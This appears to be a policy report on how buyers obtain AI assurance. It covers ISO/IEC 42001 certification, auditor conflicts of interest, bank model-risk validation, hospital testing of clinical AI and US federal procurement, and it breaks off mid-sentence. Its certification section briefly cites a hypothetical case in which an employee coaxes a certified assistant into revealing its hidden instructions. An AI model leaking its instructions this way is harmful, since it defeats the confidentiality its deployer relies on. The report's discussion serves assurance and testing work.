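Certifiers differ in how much they claim for the certificate. Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* promises independent verification that an organisation has effective processes for governing AI, which matches what the auditors examine. BSI describes the standard more ambitiously, as "designed to ensure the safe, responsible and trustworthy use of AI".

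An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't show that a model gives correct answers or refuses dangerous requests. The draft of ISO/IEC 42006 refers certifiers to separate standards if they want to put a mark of conformity on an AI product. A buyer who wants evidence of how a system behaves needs tests of the system itself. AIUC-1, a certificate linked to AI insurance, includes such tests.

*Certified Compliant, Demonstrably Vulnerable* (Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI assistant that passes a company's security review after its vendor provides all the necessary certificates. Weeks later, an employee gets the assistant to reveal its hidden instructions through casual conversation. Singh is qualified to lead ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but a hypothetical case doesn't show how often certified systems fail.

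A process audit can still catch serious neglect. The auditors must check that the company has identified the controls its risks call for and that the management system achieves its objectives. They must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the system that failed. If the screening company named bias as a major risk but never tested for it, a competent auditor should object. But if it tested the software, found some bias and recorded a plausible plan to reduce it, the company could be certified while the software was still biased.

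### Evidence from older standards

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for good studies of its effects. ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, is a useful comparison because it also covers processes rather than results, setting no limits on pollution. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,000 American industrial facilities and found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. The difference remained after controlling for each facility's earlier emissions and record of obeying the law.

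The findings for ISO 9001 are less encouraging about safety. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, comparing those that adopted the standard with similar ones that didn't. Adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales and employment grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

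The companies in both studies chose to seek certification, and better-managed companies may be more likely to do so. Matching certified companies with similar uncertified ones can't fully remove this difference. The research makes it plausible that certifying a process improves results, but its estimates of the improvement can't safely be applied to AI.

### When the audited company pays the auditor

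The company chooses and pays its certifier, which gives the certifier a reason to be lenient. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much this can matter. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report the results to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013).

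The researchers divided 473 plants at random into two groups. One group continued to choose and pay its own auditors. For the other group:

- the researchers assigned the auditors at random
- the auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund
- independent engineers measured a random sample of the same pollution sources again
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

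Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

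The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from payment. Random checks may have mattered just as much. A pollution reading is also easier to verify than an auditor's judgement that a company manages AI well, so lenient AI audits could be harder to detect.

Certification rules address some of these conflicts of interest. ISO/IEC 42006 forbids certifiers to advise their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, security, data protection or risk. They can't do a client's internal audits either. When a consultant becomes an auditor, the usual safeguard is a two-year wait before auditing a former client. Accreditation bodies also assess certifiers and can watch them at work, which is the part of the system most like the Gujarat checks.

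Under these rules, the AI company still pays the certifier, so a certifier that fails too many clients risks losing them to a competitor. The company also agrees the audit dates in advance and may object to individual auditors. The Gujarat figures are a good reason not to rely on professional rules alone, though they don't show how many AI certificates are undeserved.

ISO and the certifiers say that accreditation makes certificates credible. ISO (2025) presents ISO/IEC 42006 as a way to ensure that certifiers are competent and rigorous enough. BSI, which is accredited in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands, says its American accreditation makes it better able to help organisations show that they use AI responsibly. Accreditation does address incompetence and the most obvious conflicts of interest, but neither organisation's statement includes data on how often a second audit would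 reach the same result.

### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026, anonymous former customers accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance paperwork, of inventing evidence for security audits. They also alleged that auditors approved the resulting reports without proper checks. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that the group found 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports to be nearly identical. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies relying on flawed certificates may be legally exposed.

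The press accounts repeat claims from one anonymous group, so they don't independently confirm one another. The allegations concern SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 and don't show that anyone has faked an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. They are much weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, in which researchers measured how often auditors misreported.

### Whether companies would keep paying in a downturn

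Certification under the older standards, ISO 9001 and ISO 14001, grew during the last global financial crisis. ISO's surveys show that the worldwide number of ISO 9001 certificates rose 8%, from about 983,000 at the end of 2008 to 1,065,000 a year later. ISO 14001 certificates rose 18%, from about 189,000 to 223,000. China, whose economy kept growing, accounted for much of the increase in ISO 9001, so companies in the countries hit hardest may have behaved differently.

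Companies also have a financial reason to keep a certificate. They do most of the preparation before receiving it, and each surveillance audit takes only a third as long as the initial audit. At a hypothetical £1,500 per auditor day, the screening company would pay about £4,250 for a year's surveillance audit, so cancelling would save it little. If the certificate had been expired for more than six months, the company would have to repeat at least stage 2 of the audit to get it back.

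The screening company could cut its safety spending and still keep the certificate. Auditors check whether it follows its own policies, so managers could rewrite a policy to require fewer tests and follow the new version. They would have to show that the remaining controls still suit the company's risks, and an alert auditor might reject their reasoning. The certifier would also expect the company to report if key technical staff left. But if the company replaced monthly bias tests with yearly ones and justified the change in writing, it might keep both its certificate and the customers who asked only for a certificate.

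## Banks as buyers of AI assurance

Banks ask for evidence about AI mainly because government supervisors inspect how they manage risk. Supervisors can read a bank's records, question its managers and order it to correct problems. Large banks also have experience testing models, because they used statistical models to approve loans and spot fraud long before chatbots existed. They call this work model risk management. A central part is validation, in which people independent enough to be objective check whether a model performs as expected and where it fails.

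When a bank buys AI, its validators need some evidence that only the developer has. Most of the bank's validation spending goes to its own staff, but the developer may have to produce that evidence to win the sale.

### What supervisors expect

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk management known as SR 11-7. It was formally voluntary, but the agencies linked parts of it to "supervisory expectations", so banks couldn't be sure what would happen if they ignored it. In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with looser guidance, SR 26-2. The table draws on a comparison by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

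| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Not specified |
| Models from suppliers | Get evidence of how the supplier developed the model, validate it independently and plan for disruption | Understand the model, validate it and monitor its results |
| Size of bank | No threshold from the Federal Reserve or OCC | Most relevant above $30 billion in assets |
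| Generative AI | Did not exist yet | Outside the scope |
| Ignoring the guidance | Consequences unclear | No supervisory criticism for that alone |

The agencies left generative AI and AI agents out of SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, because these systems are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks should still use their general risk management to choose controls for them. Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies planned to ask banks "in the near future" for information about their use of generative AI.

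In November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for generative AI and agents. It uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, following a recent executive order. The OCC (2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow. A simple program that can move money may therefore be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework sets no enforceable requirements. Even so, it gives banks a reason to prepare for questions examiners may ask.

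Other supervisors are asking similar questions. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and that in September their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say three top US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, are questioning banks about their use of advanced AI and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems.

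Guidance from Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, SS1/23, is helping to bring more kinds of software, including tools that use AI, into banks' formal model checks, according to Moody's *The evolving model risk management landscape in banking*. A bank that operates in Britain and another country may find it simpler to apply the stricter country's approach everywhere.

### One purchase from inventory to monitoring

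Suppose a bank with $80 billion in assets wants an AI assistant to help with disputed card payments. The assistant would read a customer's complaint and the payment record, then draft a letter granting or refusing a refund. An employee would approve each letter. The assistant would run on a model that the bank pays a developer to use.

The bank first adds the assistant to its inventory. The entry lists the person responsible, the model's developer and version, what the assistant may do, and which data it may read.

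A risk team then assigns the assistant to a tier. According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC framework, relevant factors include the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it and how much the system does by itself. A wrong refusal could cost a customer hundreds of dollars, but the bank can correct it and an employee checks every letter, so the bank might choose the middle tier. If the bank later let the assistant pay refunds without approval, the bank would probably move it to the highest tier and test it more thoroughly.

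Next, the bank sends a questionnaire about how the developer tests the model, protects data and warns customers about changes. The developer can answer some of the questions about its processes with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but the certificate doesn't show how often the model misreads a card dispute.

Banks may get less information than they want. The agencies accept in SR 26-2 that suppliers may keep their code, data and methods secret. Regulators have complained that the companies running banks' core systems sometimes provide little transparency and can disrupt banks' checks on them (Campbell, 2026, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*). A bank that can't inspect a model has to rely more on testing its answers.

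For validation, the bank might give the assistant 1,000 old disputes and have experienced employees grade the letters. If 960 are correct, the measured accuracy is 96%. The sample leaves some uncertainty:

Margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.96 × 0.04 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 1.2 percentage points

The true accuracy on similar disputes is probably between 94.8% and 97.2%. Rare failures are harder to measure. Even if none of the 1,000 letters reveals another customer's data, the true leak rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000, or 600 leaks a year at a bank that handles 200,000 disputes annually. So the bank also needs controls that catch mistakes after launch.

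A bank's test results apply only to the version it tested. If the developer replaces the model in March, the bank can't assume that a 96% result from February still holds, so it wants the developer to keep the old version available while it tests the new one.

The bank's lawyers try to write these needs into the contract. They might ask for six months' notice before the developer withdraws a version, and to be told of any serious incident within 24 hours. They would also ask for logs of what the assistant read and wrote, so the bank can investigate a complaint. Many banks want to hold these logs themselves and object to the developer keeping a copy.

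After launch, employees check a sample of letters each month and look for changes in accuracy or complaints. Banks seem less careful with these checks than with those before launch. *Model Risk Benchmarking*, a 2026 study of 44 banks by the trade publication Risk.net, found strong validation before launch but improvised responses when models later breached their limits, even at some large lenders. Only one in five banks uses tools to monitor whether human review of generative AI works, according to WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls*. A bank that doesn't monitor this may not notice when an employee approves every letter without reading it.

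The costs divide roughly as follows:

| Step | Cost to the bank | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory and risk tier | Staff time | Almost nothing |
| Questionnaire | Staff or consultants to review the answers | Staff to write the answers, plus certificates and test reports |
| Validation | Test cases, graders and validators | Documentation and technical support |
| Contract | Lawyers and log storage | Lawyers, logging features, incident staff and servers for old versions |
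| Monitoring | Reviewers, software and new tests after each change | Notices of changes and incidents |

The developer can show the same test reports to hundreds of banks, but each bank has to test its own use of the model. Banks may be able to share more of the supplier checks in future. *Planned FDIC standards for tech vendors may help small banks* (Lucy, 2026) reports that the FDIC is in early talks with trade groups about a body that would certify technology suppliers after voluntary checks. A shared certificate would save small banks money and give them evidence they couldn't obtain alone. It could also weaken demand for anything beyond what the certifier checks.

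### Validation staff and budgets

No public figure appears to exist for what banks spend on validating generative AI. Surveys report spending less often than the number of models, which indicates how much work validators have.

The average bank in one industry survey had 175 models, split almost evenly among high, moderate and low risk, according to the Risk Management Association's *In RMA's Model Risk Management Survey, a Picture of Banks' Diligence*. The 100 respondents were senior risk managers, mostly at North American banks, and the largest banks raised the average. Deloitte (2025) surveyed banks in Europe, the Middle East and Africa and found averages of 58 models at small banks, 132 at medium banks and 365 at large banks. One very large US bank in the Risk.net study has between 2,500 and 4,999 models.

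Even these counts may miss much of the AI that banks use. The banking association ProSight reports that more banks now record AI in separate inventories. In its 2026 survey, banks of all sizes also said they had too few staff for model risk management. Risk managers have an interest in saying so, because this supports their requests for bigger budgets.

Intesa Sanpaolo, a large Italian bank, provides clearer evidence of strain. It went from fewer than 300 models in 2020 to nearly 700, and the share that its independent validators covered fell below 70%, according to Gnutti (2025), in *AI Growth Forces Banks to Reinvent Model Validation and Governance*. Gnutti runs the bank's internal validation. If both figures describe the same date, the validators could have covered as many as 490 models, more than the bank had in total in 2020. Validation may therefore have grown, but more slowly than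 the bank's use of models.

### Whether the spending holds up

The evidence suggests that banks under cost pressure keep validating models but don't hire enough people to keep up with AI. Risk.net found that model risk teams were taking on more AI work without extra resources. Another article from the same study, *From gatekeeper to coach*, describes the teams as struggling with "resource cuts". Neither finding comes from a banking crisis, when managers would cut more. The 2008 crisis is a poor guide to how they would act in another one, because supervisors tightened their expectations afterwards.

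Banks may also need fewer people for each test. Some have begun to use AI to grade the answers of other AI systems, though Risk.net found that few let it approve a system on its own. AI could raise the cost of managing model risk at first and reduce manual validation later, according to Consultancy.eu's *The evolving economics of model risk management in financial services*. In that case, a smaller validation budget wouldn't necessarily mean less testing.

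Looser supervision could reduce spending even in a good year. Suppose a bank has 58 models in each of three risk tiers, and a review takes 20 days for a high-risk model, 10 for a moderate one and 5 for a low-risk one. Under SR 11-7 it reviewed every model each year. Under SR 26-2 it decides to review moderate-risk models every two years and low-risk ones every three:

- Old schedule = 58 × (20 + 10 + 5) = 2,030 days a year
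- New schedule = 58 × (20 + 10 ÷ 2 + 5 ÷ 3) ≈ 1,547 days a year

The bank saves 24% of its reviewers' time without reviewing any high-risk model less often. It could use that time to test generative AI, or it could cut two jobs out of ten. *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say* reports that banks in the Risk.net study complained that scarce staff were spending too much time on minor models. If that complaint is fair, lighter rules could improve the testing of AI. However, banks also save money when supervisors expect less, so they have a financial reason to complain.

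US supervisors loosened other expectations in 2026. In August the OCC and FDIC adopted a rule that requires examiners to put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, processes and documentation (OCC, 2026). In September the agencies proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on suppliers with a version that would drop the lists of factors for banks to consider when negotiating contracts and monitoring suppliers (Morrison Foerster, *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance*, 2026). The new version would also accept that a bank may sometimes work with a supplier that can't share everything the bank requests. The 2023 guidance remains in place for now because the agencies have extended the comment period to 16 December (Newsroom America, *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance*, 2026).

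These changes weaken one of a bank's reasons to ask developers for documents, that an examiner might want to see them. The bank still has its own reasons to test. If the card assistant wrongly refuses refunds, the bank still faces complaints and lawsuits, and under the proposal it would remain liable for what its suppliers do when they carry out regulated banking work. Accuracy tests and logs help a bank avoid or limit such losses, so demand for them should fall less than demand for developers' documents.

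The loosening may not last or spread. In October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap limits on examiners' criticism of banks, citing the growing risks from AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Most banks in the Risk.net study expect scrutiny of their models to ease in the United States but tighten in Europe. A developer that sells to European banks will probably have to prepare the evidence anyway, and can then offer it to American banks at little extra cost.

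### The developer work that banks support

Bank demand gives developers a commercial reason to document their models, keep versions stable, provide logs and test accuracy. Version stability is a good example because it costs the developer money every month. Suppose a developer earns $100 million a year from banks at a 50% margin, and pays $4 million a year to keep old versions running for longer. If banks that supply 20% of this revenue would otherwise leave, the commercial floor protects the spending:

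$100m × 20% × 50% = $10m of profit at stake

If looser supervision made banks less strict and only 5% of the revenue depended on old versions, the profit at stake would fall to $2.5 million. The developer would then save money by withdrawing the old versions sooner. Its bank revenue could still be $100 million, so a developer's sales to banks don't show how much assurance those sales protect.

Some of this work also makes AI safer. Logs help investigators find out why a system failed, and keeping a version stable leaves time to test its replacement. But a validator at the bank checks that the assistant handles card disputes correctly and doesn't check whether the same model would help someone make a weapon. The purchase doesn't require long-horizon alignment research either.

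Banks' needs overlap most with wider AI safety in the control of agents. Supervisors want to know whether banks can restrict and stop systems that act on their own, so a developer whose agents reliably stay within their permissions has something valuable to sell. A bank can also limit the damage itself, for example by capping automatic refunds at $50 and requiring an employee's approval for anything larger. These limits would cost the developer nothing and wouldn't make the model more trustworthy.

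Banks also have an interest in developers' safeguards because criminals use AI to attack banks. Anand and colleagues report that in October the security company CrowdStrike said a person in China had probably used Anthropic's Claude Code and a Chinese-developed agent to hack South Korean banks. Better misuse filtering at Anthropic might make such an attack harder. But a single bank gains little by demanding it from its own supplier, since the attacker can switch to another developer's model. Banks would have more influence if they made the demand together. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, has urged corporate leaders to join an industry group on AI risks, which could give banks a way to make that joint demand.

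## Hospitals as buyers of AI assurance

US hospitals use AI to write up appointments, predict which patients will deteriorate, help read scans and prepare bills. A mistake can injure a patient, so hospitals have at least as much reason as banks to check a tool before relying on it, but many have less money and fewer specialists for this than banks do.

### What a hospital needs to know

Suppose a hospital is considering a tool that reads patient records and warns nurses of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The seller says the tool catches 80% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and raises no alarm for 90% of patients without sepsis (its specificity). Even if both figures hold in every hospital, the tool will be more useful in some than in others. The table compares two hypothetical hospitals that each admit 10,000 patients a year.

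| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 500 | 200 |
| Correct alarms | 400 | 160 |
| False alarms | 950 | 980 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 30% | 14% |

Nurses at Hospital B would answer six false alarms for every real one, and they might start to ignore the tool.

The seller's figures may also be wrong for a particular hospital or task. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of published studies, describes a voice system for monitoring patients that completed 94% of questions about daily activities but fewer than 10% of those about treatment.

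A tool's average sensitivity can hide bias. If 400 of Hospital A's sepsis patients belong to one ethnic group and 100 to another, the tool could catch 84% of cases in the larger group and only 64% in the smaller one, and its overall sensitivity would still be 80%. A small hospital may not be able to detect such a gap, because the margin of error on the 64% grows from about 9 percentage points with 100 patients in the smaller group to about 21 points with 20.

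Accuracy can also drift after launch as patients, treatments and record-keeping change. The same review cites a COVID-19 diagnostic tool that scored about 0.70 over its first 19 weeks, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its score ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 within that period, so a hospital that checked only once could have misjudged the tool's accuracy.

Someone also has to be accountable for errors. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's guidance, *AI Governance*, describes a "flipped responsibility" in which the hospital, rather than the vendor or regulator, is accountable for validating AI. This could change for some products. In October the American Hospital Association advised the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on how it might regulate medical devices that use generative AI, according to AHA News' *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for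 GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026).

### How Hackensack Meridian checks a tool

Hackensack Meridian Health, which runs 18 hospitals in New Jersey, says it puts every AI tool, bought or built internally, through a formal review and risk assessment. A steering committee, a clinical advisory group and a working group on automation oversee each tool from the first idea to monitoring after launch.

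An outside assessor examined this process in 2026 for a certificate from the Joint Commission, an independent body that accredits US healthcare organisations. The assessor used "tracers", a method from ordinary hospital inspections, as the system's chief digital officer, Joel Klein, explained in Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026):

1. The assessor picked a tool from the hospital system's inventory.
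2. Staff produced the vendor's contract, the data they had used to evaluate the tool, their risk rating and their plan for introducing it.
3. The assessor asked the people who use such tools whether they follow them slavishly, ignore them or don't know they exist.

One emergency nurse told the assessor's team that staff treat the AI's output as one more data point, like a white blood cell count. An auditor who read only the policies would have missed this evidence.

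Hackensack Meridian's certification took three weeks, but it had already been using its governance framework for four years, according to Healthcare Dive's *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification* (2026). A hospital without a framework would need much longer.

### What the work costs

*Paying for clinical AI* reports staffing figures for an academic health system that gave more than 2,400 clinicians access to DAX, a Microsoft tool that drafts notes from recorded appointments. The tool had no apparent added cost per user, but ten people worked on installation, training, support and troubleshooting. At a hypothetical $120,000 per person, the team would cost $1.2 million a year, or $500 per clinician. Most of that would pay for keeping the tool running rather than testing whether its notes were accurate.

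Ferrum Health's *Explore your AI Deployment Cost* cites a Stanford estimate that integrating one AI model into a hospital's work costs more than $200,000. Ferrum benefits from a high estimate because it sells a platform that it says reduces the cost to $44,250. The Stanford figure also covers more than validation.

Monitoring takes staff time for as long as a hospital uses an AI tool. UW Health in Wisconsin reviews its AI every week, according to *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*. If eight people met for an hour weekly, the meetings alone would take 416 staff hours a year.

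Clinicians' time is the scarcest resource in testing a hospital's AI. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) found that grading criteria written by clinicians cost about 1,000 times as much as criteria written by a language model. A hospital could therefore test far more answers by having a language model write the criteria, but it would still need clinicians to check that the criteria penalise the mistakes that hurt patients.

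### How many hospitals use and test AI

In 2025, 81% of US hospitals used some kind of AI, according to a national survey of 2,203 hospitals analysed in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026). More hospitals used generative AI (77%) than predictive AI (69%), which estimates risks such as sepsis or a missed appointment. The most common use, at 73% of hospitals, was drafting notes from recorded appointments.

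The share of hospitals using generative AI built into their electronic health records rose from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. Richwine and colleagues compare the 32% with a 2025 figure of 77%, but that comparison overstates the growth because the 77% also includes tools outside the health records.

The latest national figures on testing appear to be from 2024 and cover only predictive AI. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed answers from 1,587 hospitals that used it:

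| Check | At least a few models | All or most models | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

The share of hospitals that checked all or most of their models for bias rose from 44% in 2023 to 57% in 2024. But hospitals reported these figures themselves, and the survey didn't measure how good the tests were, so a hospital could count a comparison of two groups of 20 patients as a bias check.

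Weaker evidence is less favorable to hospitals. HIT Consultant (2025) reported a survey by the market research company Black Book in which only 29% of hospitals had enforced AI policies that included an inventory of models and formal sign-offs.

Independent hospitals lag furthest behind. The next table uses Chang and colleagues' 2024 data. Its last three columns cover only hospitals that use predictive AI and appear to count those that check all or most of their models.

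| Type of hospital | Uses predictive AI | Checks accuracy | Checks for bias | Monitors after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Urban | 81% | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Rural | 56% | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| 400 or more beds | 96% | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% | 53% |

Whether a hospital checks the accuracy of AI tools depends more on belonging to a health system than on size. Small hospitals are 9 percentage points less likely than large ones to check accuracy, while independent hospitals are 35 points less likely than system members. This may be partly because a system can test a tool once for all its hospitals. The survey asked about tests on data from "your hospital or health system", so a small member hospital could count tests done at headquarters.

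Independent hospitals also use less AI, which limits the number of patients exposed to untested tools. About 22% of all independent hospitals use predictive AI without reporting that they checked most of it for accuracy (37% × 59%), almost the same as the 21% of hospitals that belong to a system (86% × 24%).

### Certification and shared testing

The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a standards organisation, published guidance on using AI responsibly in September 2025. CHAI followed it with detailed playbooks in May 2026, and the Joint Commission launched its certificate in June. The certificate covers an organisation's governance, data management, work on bias, monitoring and staff training. It doesn't certify individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*.

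Hackensack Meridian became the first holder in August. CHAI's chief executive said many of its members were preparing to apply, but CHAI helped design the programme and wants it to succeed. Healthcare Dive reports that the fee depends on an organisation's type and size but gives no amount.

URAC, another accreditation body, assesses both hospitals that use AI and companies that develop it for healthcare. Developers must explain how they test products before launch, deal with drift and tell customers about limitations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *URAC starts AI accreditation for users and developers of health AI*. Healthcare Innovation's *First Organizations Earn URAC’s AI Accreditation* reports that the first three organisations to pass were Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx. None appears to be a hospital. URAC warns that its accreditation doesn't certify that an AI system is safe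 or effective. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same limit.

A third programme, from the American College of Radiology, is for radiology facilities. It will begin with ten pilot sites in 2027, according to *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities* (Jeffries, 2026).

The Joint Commission's AI certificate is voluntary, and coverage of its launch and first holder mentions no insurer or other purchaser that requires it. A hospital that dropped it might lose little except publicity. That could change, because the 2025 guidance will probably inform future accreditation, according to the National Law Review. Many US hospitals rely on the Joint Commission's main accreditation to qualify for payments from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. If the Joint Commission added AI requirements to that accreditation, few of those hospitals could ignore them without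 risking their Medicare payments.

A certificate for good processes doesn't solve the small hospital's problem of having too few patients for a reliable test. A shared testing laboratory could solve it by pooling records from many hospitals. If a test cost $100,000, fifty hospitals would spend $5 million running it separately, but a laboratory could run it once and charge each hospital $2,000. The laboratory would also have enough patients to compare ethnic groups. Hospital B would still have to count its own false alarms, because the pooled result would be an average across hospitals. If sellers paid for the tests, the laboratory would have the same reason to be lenient as a certifier whose clients choose and pay it.

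### Whether checks delay useful tools

Some people in healthcare worry that oversight will make AI too slow or expensive to be worthwhile. In an interview quoted in *Got cash for the AI babysitter?* (Becker's Hospital Review), Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, asked whether AI would be viable if it increased the cost of care by 20%. Delay can also harm patients. If Hospital A spent three months validating a sepsis tool that worked as promised, it would miss about 100 correct alarms, some of them for patients whom doctors would treat later without the alarm.

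Survey data offer some support for this worry. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) grouped hospitals by how many of three checks (accuracy, bias and monitoring) they applied to most of their predictive models. The table shows when each group adopted generative AI.

| Checks on most predictive models | Already used generative AI in 2024 | Planned to within a year | Total |
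|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 19% | 48% |
| One | 61% | 18% | 79% |
| All three | 40% | 40% | 80% |

Hospitals with the most thorough checks were slower to start using generative AI than those with one check, but just as likely to be using it or planning to within a year. Hospitals with none of the checks were the least likely to adopt it soon. This suggests that thorough testing may delay a tool by some months but rarely keeps it out. The survey can't show that testing caused the delay, however. For-profit hospitals test more than others, and only 6.5% of them already used generative AI, while 51% planned to within a year. Their owners may have scheduled a later purchase for reasons unrelated to testing.

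Defenders of assurance reply that checks can match the risk and the size of the organisation. URAC's chief executive, Shawn Griffin, told Fierce Healthcare that the accreditor wouldn't expect a community health centre to have the same AI governance as a large academic hospital. A hospital could approve a scheduling tool after a brief check and spend its clinicians' time testing a sepsis alarm. This flexibility is a good answer to complaints about uniform rules, but it doesn't help a hospital with nobody qualified to test the alarm.

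### When hospital money is short

AI often adds to a hospital's costs without bringing in revenue, and validating it costs more still. *Why AI is good for our health but may hurt our wallets* (2024) points out that insurers pay for medical care, and a licence for note-writing software doesn't count as care.

A hypothetical hospital with $200 million in revenue and a 2% margin has a surplus of $4 million. Hospitals that use AI use it for about nine purposes on average, according to Richwine and colleagues. At Stanford's figure of $200,000 per model, integrating one model for each purpose would cost $1.8 million, or 45% of the surplus. Richwine and colleagues also found that hospitals in the top fifth for operating margin were 11 percentage points more likely than the rest to use AI, after controlling for other differences. Poorer hospitals may therefore save money by not buying a tool, which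 removes the need to validate it.

Monitoring tools already in use is probably the easiest check to cut. A hospital has to decide whether to approve a new tool, but it can skip a monthly review without anyone noticing. Hospitals are already less consistent about monitoring than about vetting new tools. Digital Health Insights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) reports that almost all health systems now have a process for vetting new tools, but raises the question of who checks a tool eighteen months later. The surveys don't follow hospitals through a budget squeeze, so they can't show how much monitoring hospitals would keep.

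A hospital could instead try to pass the work to the seller. Chang and colleagues report that 82% of independent hospitals that use predictive AI get at least some of it from their electronic records supplier, and only 23% develop any themselves. That supplier could test its models for hundreds of customers at once. But a 25-bed rural hospital usually has to accept standard terms, while Hackensack Meridian could negotiate a long contract with one of its largest corporate partners.

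Sellers have a commercial reason to do this testing only if enough customers would leave if it stopped, as with the old model versions that developers keep running for banks. If budget cuts left hospitals with too few people to read the results, fewer hospitals would insist on the tests. Sellers might then stop testing at the same time as hospitals were reducing their own checks.

Hospitals often buy AI tools from companies that did not develop the underlying model. Among hospitals with generative AI, 85% use tools from third parties and 61% use tools from their records supplier. Many of these companies pay to use a model from a developer such as OpenAI. A hospital that insists on accurate notes gives the toolmaker a reason to choose a better model. But the toolmaker could also meet that demand by adding its own checks to a cheaper model, and the developer of the better model would then earn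 nothing.

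## Government purchasing and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can demand evidence about AI from its own suppliers without passing a law that binds everyone else. US federal agencies ask suppliers for secure systems, documents about their models, and models that give politically neutral answers. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, also wants suppliers to accept every lawful use of their AI. When Anthropic refused in February 2026, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk and began removing its models.

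### What federal agencies ask for

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues memoranda that tell agencies how to buy AI. Two from April 2025 contain most of the safety requirements. M-25-21 requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects on people and keep monitoring it. A system that helps decide who receives benefits would count. Agencies do most of this testing themselves, as banks and hospitals do. M-25-22 covers contracts, including who owns the government's data and how an agency can avoid depending on one supplier.

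FedRAMP assessors check a cloud service against a list of security controls covering areas such as access, encryption and responses to break-ins. The highest level, FedRAMP High, has more than 400 controls. Claude gained approval at that level in June 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic also obtained clearance to work on Top Secret projects after 18 months of vetting. These checks protect the government's data but don't test the model's answers.

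A newer memorandum, M-26-04, mainly concerns truthfulness and political neutrality. OMB's director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, applied an executive order against "woke AI" to every large language model that agencies buy. A model must answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty. Its developer must not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The supplier has to provide at least:

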